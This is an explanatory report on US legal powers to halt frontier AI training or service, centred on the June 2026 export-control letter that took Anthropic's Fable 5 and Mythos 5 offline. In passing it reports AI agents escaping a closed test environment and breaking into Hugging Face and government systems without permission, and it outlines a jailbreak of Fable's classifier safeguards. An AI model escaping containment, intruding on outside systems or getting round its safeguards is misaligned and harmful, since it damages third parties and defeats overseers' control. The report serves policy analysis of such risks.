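# Government powers to order or enforce a halt to frontier AI development

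## What does it mean for a government to halt frontier AI development?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Current examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Lawmakers usually identify such models by the computing power used to train them, their cost, or the developer's revenue. A government halts frontier AI development when it legally requires a company to stop some part of the work on such a model. A voluntary pause does not count as a halt, because the company can resume work without breaking any law. Legislatures wrote much of the law that officials might use for a halt before the technology existed, to govern weapons exports, wartime production or telecommunications. Lawyers disagree about how far it applies to AI.

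The question became practical in 2026. That spring, Anthropic kept its model Mythos from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. In July, several of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a closed test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute had also disclosed serious containment failures, according to *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026). *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites polling in which six in ten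 US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development, though probably few of them had a particular legal instrument in mind.

### From training run to daily service

A model starts as an architecture, a design for a very large calculation, filled with numbers that are not yet useful. During a training run, thousands of chips in a data centre process text and other data, compare the model's predictions with what came next, and adjust the numbers so that later predictions improve slightly. The numbers produced after weeks or months of this are the model weights. Weights and architecture together make up the entire working model, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it.

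Engineers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. If a government orders a halt partway through a run, the company still has a partly trained model. It could resume training from the last saved copy later, or use that copy as it is, unless the order also covers saved copies.

Developers often start using a model internally before its training has finished. Their staff test it, write code with it and have it do AI research. People outside the company can't use the model at this point, but it can still harm them. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of admissions by companies that their agents had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, in some cases during testing. The targets of OpenAI's agents included US and Australian government websites.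 A government power that applies only from the day of release would not cover such tests on an unreleased model.

Some releases are more open than others. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a selected group of private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. More often, a company opens a model to the public through an app or an interface that other firms' software can send requests to. Either way, the weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download.

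The stage after release is continued service, in which the developer keeps the model running and answers requests. A company can end this quickly. In June 2026, after a letter from the US Commerce Department, Anthropic switched off two models for all users within hours and kept them off for 18 days. A developer that has published a model's weights has no equivalent step, because it cannot recall copies that other people already hold.

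A legal power over one of these stages does not necessarily cover the others. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey of US law, sorts powers by whether they could help control AI hardware, the creation of models, or their dissemination. It lists federal review of foreign investment, for example, as possibly relevant to hardware and creation but not to dissemination. It has no separate category for internal use, which is hard to leave out after the incidents of 2026.

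Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that an export control on the weights alone would not affect ordinary users of an online model, since the weights never leave the developer's servers. The same control would bar some of the developer's foreign employees from their work. It would therefore disrupt internal use but not public service, nearly the reverse of what most people would expect from an order against a dangerous product.

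OpenAI made separate decisions about training and release in September. On 25 September it paused training of its most capable models. Three days later, citing safety, it said it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, then its newest model, from release, as Lau and colleagues report. OpenAI could have taken either step without the other, so a government that wanted to compel both would need authority over training and over release.

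### What makes an order binding

An official can ask a company to stop developing frontier AI, but the company has no legal duty to comply. It may well do so anyway, particularly if it sells to the government. A binding order needs legal authority, a factual finding, a specified recipient, a penalty and a process for review.

Legal authority means a provision in a statute or the constitution that lets a particular official give a particular kind of order. Most such provisions set conditions, such as a threat to national security, and the official must find that the condition is met. This is difficult during a training run because nobody can test a model that isn't finished. The evidence would have to come from tests on saved copies of the partly trained model, the behaviour of earlier models, or the amount of computing power in use.

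The addressee is the person or company that must obey the order. Many AI developers rent their computing power, so the firm that designs a model may not be the one that can cut the electricity, and an order to the developer does not automatically bind the data centre's owner. The penalty, which can be a fine, a criminal prosecution or the loss of a licence, gives the addressee a reason to comply even when compliance is expensive. A fine that is small compared with the value of the finished model may not be enough. Review lets the addressee challenge the order before a court or another independent body. An order that its target cannot contest anywhere invites a constitutional challenge on that ground, though officials in a hurry may regard review as an obstacle.

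The June letter to Anthropic named its addressee, cited its legal basis and, according to the law firm Spencer Fane, was backed by criminal penalties. But it gave little factual support. The regulation that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses, and the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the letter did not explain which such uses the two models enabled.

### Statutes, executive orders, agency orders and injunctions

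In the United States, an order to halt could take several legal forms. One is a statute, a law that Congress passes with the president's signature or by overriding a veto. Congress can use a statute to create a new power and attach penalties to it, but it seldom does so quickly.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct how agencies use powers they already have, but it cannot create a new power over private companies. Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial mobilisation, to require developers to report on the training of large models. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Trump's own Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, sets up a voluntary review before release but does not require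 licensing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

An agency order is a command from a department or regulator to a particular company under a statutory power, whereas a regulation binds everyone in a category. An order can be faster, because an agency must normally consult the public before it adopts a regulation but can sometimes issue an order to one company the same day.

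An injunction is a judge's order to do something or stop doing it. To get one, a party must bring a lawsuit, show a legal claim and persuade the court. Anyone who disobeys the order risks punishment for contempt. A preliminary injunction preserves the parties' positions until the court decides the case. Governments can both seek injunctions and be subject to them. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If the court agreed, its order would restrict development itself. A company can ask a court to block an official's order, or to grant a stay, which suspends the order while judges examine whether it is lawful.

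The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default rules for federal agencies. Before adopting a regulation, an agency must ordinarily publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its final choice. People harmed by an agency's action can sue, and a court can set the action aside if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required step or acted arbitrarily, for example by ignoring important evidence. The APA does not govern the president personally, so challengers usually sue the agency that carries out the president's instruction. Congress can also exempt a field from much of the APA, as it has for export controls.

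Those exemptions appeal to an administration that wants to move fast, and they worry lawyers for the same reason. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticises Executive Order 14409 for resting on broad executive discretion and seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Ordinary rulemaking is slow even when Congress sets a deadline. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill, would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days for each of three sets of rules (summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which is long enough for a large training run to start and finish.

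### A training run that must stop tonight

Suppose a developer is one month into a three-month training run in a data centre in the United States and has released nothing. This evening, senior officials conclude that the run is too dangerous to continue and want it stopped tonight.

The case is deliberately hard. Many regulatory powers depend on some contact between a company and the outside world, such as a sale, an export, a misleading advertisement or an injured customer. Here there is no obvious contact, because an American company is running calculations on American soil and showing the results to nobody outside the company. If officials wait for the release, their legal position probably improves, but by then the model exists, the staff have been using it for weeks, and a thief could have copied the weights.

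The following chapters assess each legal route in this case by its reach, speed and legal durability. Reach is whether the power covers training itself, or only release, service or the movement of weights across a border. Speed is the time between the decision to halt and the chips stopping. Officials in the example want this to take hours, and a procedure that takes longer than two months is useless to them because the training run will have ended. Legal durability is whether the order would survive in court, beginning with the first request for a stay or a preliminary injunction, which the company's lawyers could file within days.

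A route can do well on one test and badly on another. A new statute aimed at training would reach far enough and would probably last, but Congress would have to pass it before it was needed. A letter under an old statute can go out immediately, but a judge may later reject the reading of the law it rests on. Even a legally doubtful order stops the training run for as long as the company obeys it. That may be enough if officials need only three weeks to examine the saved copies of the model, but not if they want to prevent the model from ever existing.

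### The position in US law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal statute expressly authorises an official to stop a training run. Bullock and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the government could not build a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI out of existing powers. They did find statutes that might supply parts of one, some of them open to serious legal challenge. In May 2026, Ball and Frazier considered a much milder measure, requiring companies to submit models for testing before release. They doubt that the president can compel even this under the Defense Production Act, the main sanctions statute or the Communications Act of 1934. Their argument does not settle whether an official could stop a training run, since a statute could in principle allow a prohibition without allowing an inspection. But it suggests that courts might be sceptical of a bolder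 claim based on the same statutes.

Proposals in Congress would change this. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development, clearly including training, until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that it considers too dangerous (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released a further outline on 19 November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, published four days later, reviewed three California and federal proposals and noted that none had become law.

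The elections of November 2026 may not alter that soon. Londono observes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that members of the new Congress want stronger regulation, but any bill must get past a president who prefers a light touch. The White House has favoured voluntary commitments, including an accord that Trump signed with the leaders of six companies on 29 September. It also has a framework for frontier models, which Conner calls a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Whatever it contains, such a framework cannot create a power that Congress has not granted.

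In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman expects that without a dedicated law, officials will keep improvising with export controls and by designating companies as supply-chain risks. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter was the first use of export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

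## How did the US government take two AI models offline in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the main model's answer when a request looks dangerous. A jailbreak is a method of getting past such safeguards.

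Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak within days. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstruct what happened next in *The week that changed AI*. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another matter, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials and Anthropic's leaders spent much of Friday on the phone. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 pm both models were offline for everyone.

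Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a "foreign person", which for individuals means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. American customers in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable. But the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off all its users. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A company that can sort its users this way could respond to a similar order by disconnecting only the foreign ones, which would halt much less than this order did.

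The government gave allies no exemption. President Trump turned down British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for one, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

### The earlier request and the 90-minute deadline

The two sides disagree about whether the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites three anonymous officials who say it did. By their account, they urged Anthropic to pull Fable and work with them on the vulnerability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but promised nothing, and Bessent told him that he was making a "bad decision". David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, has said publicly that officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the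 model and that he declined, according to Tom's Hardware. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that nobody had asked the company for anything, and that officials gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat.

Both accounts agree that officials told Anthropic by phone on Friday, before any letter existed, that they wanted the model down, and that Anthropic kept it running. They disagree about whether the company had a real choice and how much officials told it.

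Most likely, the 90-minute deadline came with a spoken demand that had no legal force, and Lutnick sent the letter after Anthropic had let the time pass. An Anthropic source told Axios the day after the letter that the deadline came in a phone call at 1 pm, so it would have run out at 2:30 pm, nearly three hours before the letter arrived. Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the export controls. Some later summaries attach the deadline to the letter instead. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), for example, says Anthropic received roughly 90 minutes to comply with the directive.

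The government tested Fable before the launch and, according to Axios' source, raised no objection. Meanwhile, relations had worsened over Mythos. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to it, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the controls stemmed partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If these reports are right, Amazon's jailbreak determined when the letter was sent but was not the only reason for it.

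### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government described the jailbreak as serious. Sacks, as quoted by Rozenshtein, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials told Politico that they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", but they have not published it.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown. It wrote that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that a demonstration had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In its longer account of 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's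 GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. These results suggest that taking Fable offline deprived attackers of very little.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but some outsiders reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed well out of line with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

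The officials' concern makes more sense if it was about the model behind the safeguards rather than the particular bugs. Since Fable and Mythos were one model, a jailbreak that worked across many tasks would have given the public something close to Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had found such a "universal" jailbreak, though it expected someone eventually would. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes one official giving a further reason, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national-security systems, which might take weeks. Anthropic could not have met that condition by improving Fable.

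Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. It mentioned none of the reasons that officials gave to reporters, and only the ground in the letter, on which Commerce acted, had a basis in statute.

### How the letter worked

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to control the export of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Ordinarily, BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check their products against it. BIS can instead send one company an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies it that it now needs a licence for a given export.

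BIS had sent such letters fairly often before 2026. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), BIS usually wrote to inform a US company that it needed a licence to sell semiconductors or chipmaking equipment to certain Chinese buyers, and a public rule often followed. Those letters concerned physical goods and particular customers.

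Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 Act, authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

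Lutnick relied on these to require a licence for sending the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could apply for a licence or wait for Commerce to withdraw the letter. If it did neither and kept serving foreigners, it risked criminal and civil penalties.

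Both provisions fit the order poorly. The regulation concerns military intelligence in a few countries, but the order also covered a Canadian accountant. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing diversion, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about the statute on 18 June (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that section 4817(b)(2) requires before it identifies a technology as subject to control. Commerce could answer that interim controls exist for cases that cannot wait for that process, but no court has decided whether that is correct.

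### Is using a model an export?

Both provisions apply only if something leaves the country or reaches a foreign person. With an AI model, that could be its weights, its answers, or simply the ability to use it.

Export law fits the models' weights best. If Anthropic emailed a copy to Paris, it would be exporting an item in a fairly ordinary sense. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States also counts as an export, to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The Harvard Law Review essay says that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. Mayer Brown is less certain. The statute defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and Lutnick did not specify the item. A Biden-era regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, would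 have settled much of this by putting model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

A more inventive argument is that the model's answers are the controlled information. Rozenshtein suggests that if a model writes out what a person needs to carry out a cyberattack, the answer may be "information necessary" for using a controlled item, and the user plainly receives it. This theory could support a control on dangerous answers, but it does not easily support Lutnick's letter, which required a licence for the models and did not mention their answers. The Harvard essay adds that a ban on the model restricts answers that do not exist yet, because nobody has asked for them.

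The central issue in the shutdown was access to the models. If an engineer in Toronto types a question to Fable, it goes to a server, which runs the model and sends back text. She never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Commerce's own rules give several reasons to think that only the text has been exported.

BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a "release" requires a person to learn something about the underlying technology. A brief look at an item, or a merely theoretical chance to examine it, is therefore not necessarily a release. The definition of a deemed export also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, as opposed to the source code that programmers write. A company may therefore give object code to a foreign employee in the United States without making a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code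 from it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a customer who uses software remotely, without receiving the software or its source code, has not received an export. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

Commerce's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival acquires some of the original's abilities without obtaining the weights. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make access one. The comparison is imperfect, since by Anthropic's account distillation is already happening on a large scale. But distillation takes a huge number of queries, and Lutnick's order applied even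 to a foreigner who wanted to ask a single question.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that current law does not cover remote access, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has. If the bill became law, Commerce would have a much stronger legal basis for a letter about an online service, provided that the model itself was a controlled item.

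Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at Commerce, went further in a post quoted by Gizmodo, calling the letter so badly drafted that it might not restrict access through a chatbot at all. If he is right, Anthropic could have kept Fable available worldwide and only kept its foreign staff away from the weights. Anthropic faced a threat of prosecution and did not test that reading. Commerce clearly read the letter more broadly. When it relaxed the controls on 26 June, it waived the licence for an "export" of Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees. That waiver would have been pointless for customers of a hosted model unless access counted as an export.

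### A lawsuit that ended before a ruling

Section 4821 of title 50 exempts export controls from much of the APA, including its rulemaking procedures and its provisions on judicial review. A developer therefore cannot have an is-informed letter set aside merely because Commerce ignored evidence or explained its decision badly. Those would probably have been the easiest arguments to make against the June letter.

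Despite the exemption, a company can still argue that the order violates the Constitution or that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers. The second argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that Commerce had exceeded the Act by placing it on an export blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington was willing to consider the claim, but it required the company to show that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory limit, and concluded that the company was unlikely to do so. Cremean (2026) argues more generally that courts will uphold agencies' decisions on exports.

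Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground", and Commerce does seem to have the weaker arguments on the meaning of "export". But a court that asks only whether Commerce crossed a clear line might accept even a strained reading of "release". A challenger could have a better chance with the notice requirement in section 4817, because it is a specific duty in the Act itself.

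One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The American legal-technology company, which has employees in Canada, claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it had built into its platform, and argued that the directive exceeded the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. The controls were gone a week later. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, and no court ruled on the directive. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's commentary comes from one side of the lawsuit.

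Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, although it was already in court over the Pentagon's separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk. In that case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim". HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may get a company a faster and better result than a lawsuit. That was probably true here, but if each target prefers to settle, the government can use a doubtful power repeatedly without a judge ever examining it.

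### What Anthropic gave to get the models back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, and talks continued through the following week. The first concession came on 26 June, when Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place for four more days.

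In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. Anthropic reports that it succeeds in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

The withdrawal had conditions. Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick gave no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic also publicly promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas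 relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for joint testing.

The letter had thus given the government leverage over models that did not exist yet. Review before release was voluntary under Executive Order 14409, but Anthropic now had commitments to keep and could face an export control if it broke them.

Commerce defended its actions before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, acknowledged that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and said that no such review was required, S&P Global (2026) reports. He explained that the departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications but need not sign off on is-informed letters. His answer was about letters in general and did not address the separate procedure in section 4817, which the four House members had asked about.

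Kessler also denied that the decision had rested on a phone call from Jassy, saying it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks. He named Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers at the centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has reported their view correctly, the centre's evaluation is an odd basis for an emergency order, though strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very dangerous model.

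Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Commerce evidently thinks it could send another letter like the one in June. Members of both parties voiced criticism at the hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement.

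### The same letter, sent during a training run

The June letter did not stop any training. Lutnick named two finished models, and Anthropic remained free to train others. To stop a training run the same day, officials could write a similar letter naming the unfinished model. That would be quick enough, since the June shutdown came about a day after Jassy's call and less than five hours after the letter.

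But such a letter would not require the company to turn off any chips. When an American company trains a model in an American data centre, the weights stay in the country, and US citizens and permanent residents can work on them without releasing them to a foreign person. The company would need a licence to do part of the training run abroad or to move a saved copy of the model to a foreign data centre. Otherwise the letter would affect only the company's foreign staff.

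That effect could be serious, because engineers watch a run around the clock and repair faults, while researchers test the saved copies for dangerous abilities. Under the deemed-export rule, everyone on these teams with a work visa would have to stop handling the weights immediately. Foreign-born employees who are now citizens or permanent residents could continue, so the damage would depend on the immigration status of a fairly small number of specialists. Losing a few of them would slow training, and a company that lost the only people who understood some part of the system might pause the run because it could no longer supervise it properly.

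A company under such controls might also continue training with fewer people overseeing the work. Rozenshtein warned in June that a control on weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and during a training run the absent staff might include those testing whether the model was safe. Anthropic's experience suggests that a capable company can work around the loss for a while. Its foreign employees could not use either model without a licence for the first 14 days of the controls, but it still developed and tested a new classifier within the 18 days. However, that is a far smaller job than a frontier training run, and Anthropic had the government's help.

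The officials would also have to state a ground, and the regulation that Lutnick used requires a risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain or use the item. They could try to argue that Chinese spies might steal the half-trained weights, but a fear that the model would escape its developer's control would not qualify, because that danger does not depend on foreigners obtaining or using the model.

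## Can existing US emergency powers stop a training run?

The president also has emergency powers that do not depend on an export, unlike the one behind the June letter. Congress wrote most of them between 1934 and 1977, and none mentions AI. The allocation power in the Defense Production Act comes closest to stopping a domestic training run. Officials could probably use it to take the chips off a run for a few days, but they would struggle to defend the order in court if they had no other use for the chips.

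### Priorities and allocations

Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the president two main powers over companies. The president can require a company to perform government contracts before all others. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that agencies use this power regularly, for software as well as hardware. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities however he or she considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. The government used this second power during the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers.

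The required findings are fairly loose. Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of "national defense", which now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The test is stricter in some cases, where the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough without serious disruption to the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats these findings as a condition for using Title I at all. But the statute, at 50 U.S.C. 4511(b), requires them only for orders that control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, so an order to a single data centre might not need them.

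Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Bullock and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no administration had used it since the Cold War ended, citing a government report covering 2019. They missed a case from April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the power to stop companies from exporting masks, gloves and some other medical supplies without its permission. This is a useful precedent for a halt because the agency forbade something at very short notice, although it did so to keep scarce goods available to American hospitals.

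The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026 to get more from the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein considers two demands Hegseth might have made. If he wanted Anthropic's model Claude without the contract's restrictions, he could argue that it was the same product on new terms, and the broad wording of the allocation power would help him. If he wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, he would be asking for a new product, and the Act does not clearly let the government compel a company to make something it does not already make.

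An order to stop training avoids that problem because the company doesn't have to make anything new. However, Title I exists to get the government things it needs for defence, and a halt alone doesn't provide any.

### Moving the chips to other work

If a developer is one month into a three-month training run, officials could try to displace the run with a priority order. The Commerce Department gives priority contracts one of two ratings, DO or DX. DX orders take precedence over DO orders, and both take precedence over ordinary business. The Pentagon could place a DX order for most of the data centre's capacity for the next two months.

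A DX order would work best if the developer rents its chips, because the order would then go to the cloud company, which sells computing time to anyone who pays and so has little ground for refusing. A company normally has two weeks to accept or reject a DX order, but Commerce's regulations let an agency demand an answer within hours in an emergency. The government would have to pay for the computing time. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, 100,000 chips for two months would cost about $290 million. The Pentagon could afford that, but the expense would be hard to explain if the chips sat idle.

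A developer that owns its data centre might not sell computing time, and the regulations let a company reject a priority order for a service it does not perform, unless Commerce directs otherwise. But the developer does sell access to its released models, so the Pentagon could order an enormous number of answers from them and force the company to move chips from training to running those models. If nobody needed the answers, a judge would probably conclude that the order was a pretext for stopping the training.

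An allocation order is more direct. Under Commerce's regulations, one kind of allocation order, called a directive, can require a company to stop producing an item, stop using certain facilities or divert them to another purpose. On its face, that covers an instruction to stop using particular chips for a particular training run. Bullock and colleagues similarly suggest that the government order companies that fail to meet licensing requirements to put other work ahead of potentially dangerous frontier models. They call this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I.

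The regulations also make such an order harder to defend. As a matter of policy, the government should allocate only when priority orders cannot meet defence needs or would badly disrupt the economy, and should spread the burden fairly among suppliers. An order that singles out one company, whose chips the military does not need, fits neither policy. Commerce could amend its regulations, but probably not by tonight.

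Critics of the Biden reporting rule argued that the Defense Production Act is about production and cannot support restrictions. Bullock and colleagues found this unconvincing, because safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product. That reasoning does not cover an order meant to prevent the product from being made. The government could reply that every allocation deprives somebody. During the Korean War, for example, a civilian factory that got no copper had to stop making copper goods. But that copper was used for weapons, whereas an order that left chips idle would take them from a civilian user without supplying the military.

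Officials could strengthen their case by using the chips for defence work, such as testing the saved copies of the model for dangerous abilities or searching government software for flaws that such a model could exploit. The order would then resemble an ordinary allocation that happens to displace a training run. The company would call the work a pretext, but judges are usually reluctant to second-guess the executive on what defence requires.

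The penalties for wilfully disobeying a Title I order are weak, at most a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to deter a frontier developer, though its executives may worry about prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. Rozenshtein reports that Charlie Bullock expects a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. A data-centre owner has even less reason to resist, because section 707 of the Act protects it from liability for damages if it breaks its contract with the developer to obey an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

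### Requiring reports on a run

Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where he considers this necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Biden relied on it for his 2023 reporting order, which required companies to report on training runs, who held the model weights, how the holders protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Companies had to start reporting by late January 2024. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent regulation requiring quarterly reports from any company planning a training run above 10^26 operations, but it had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order.

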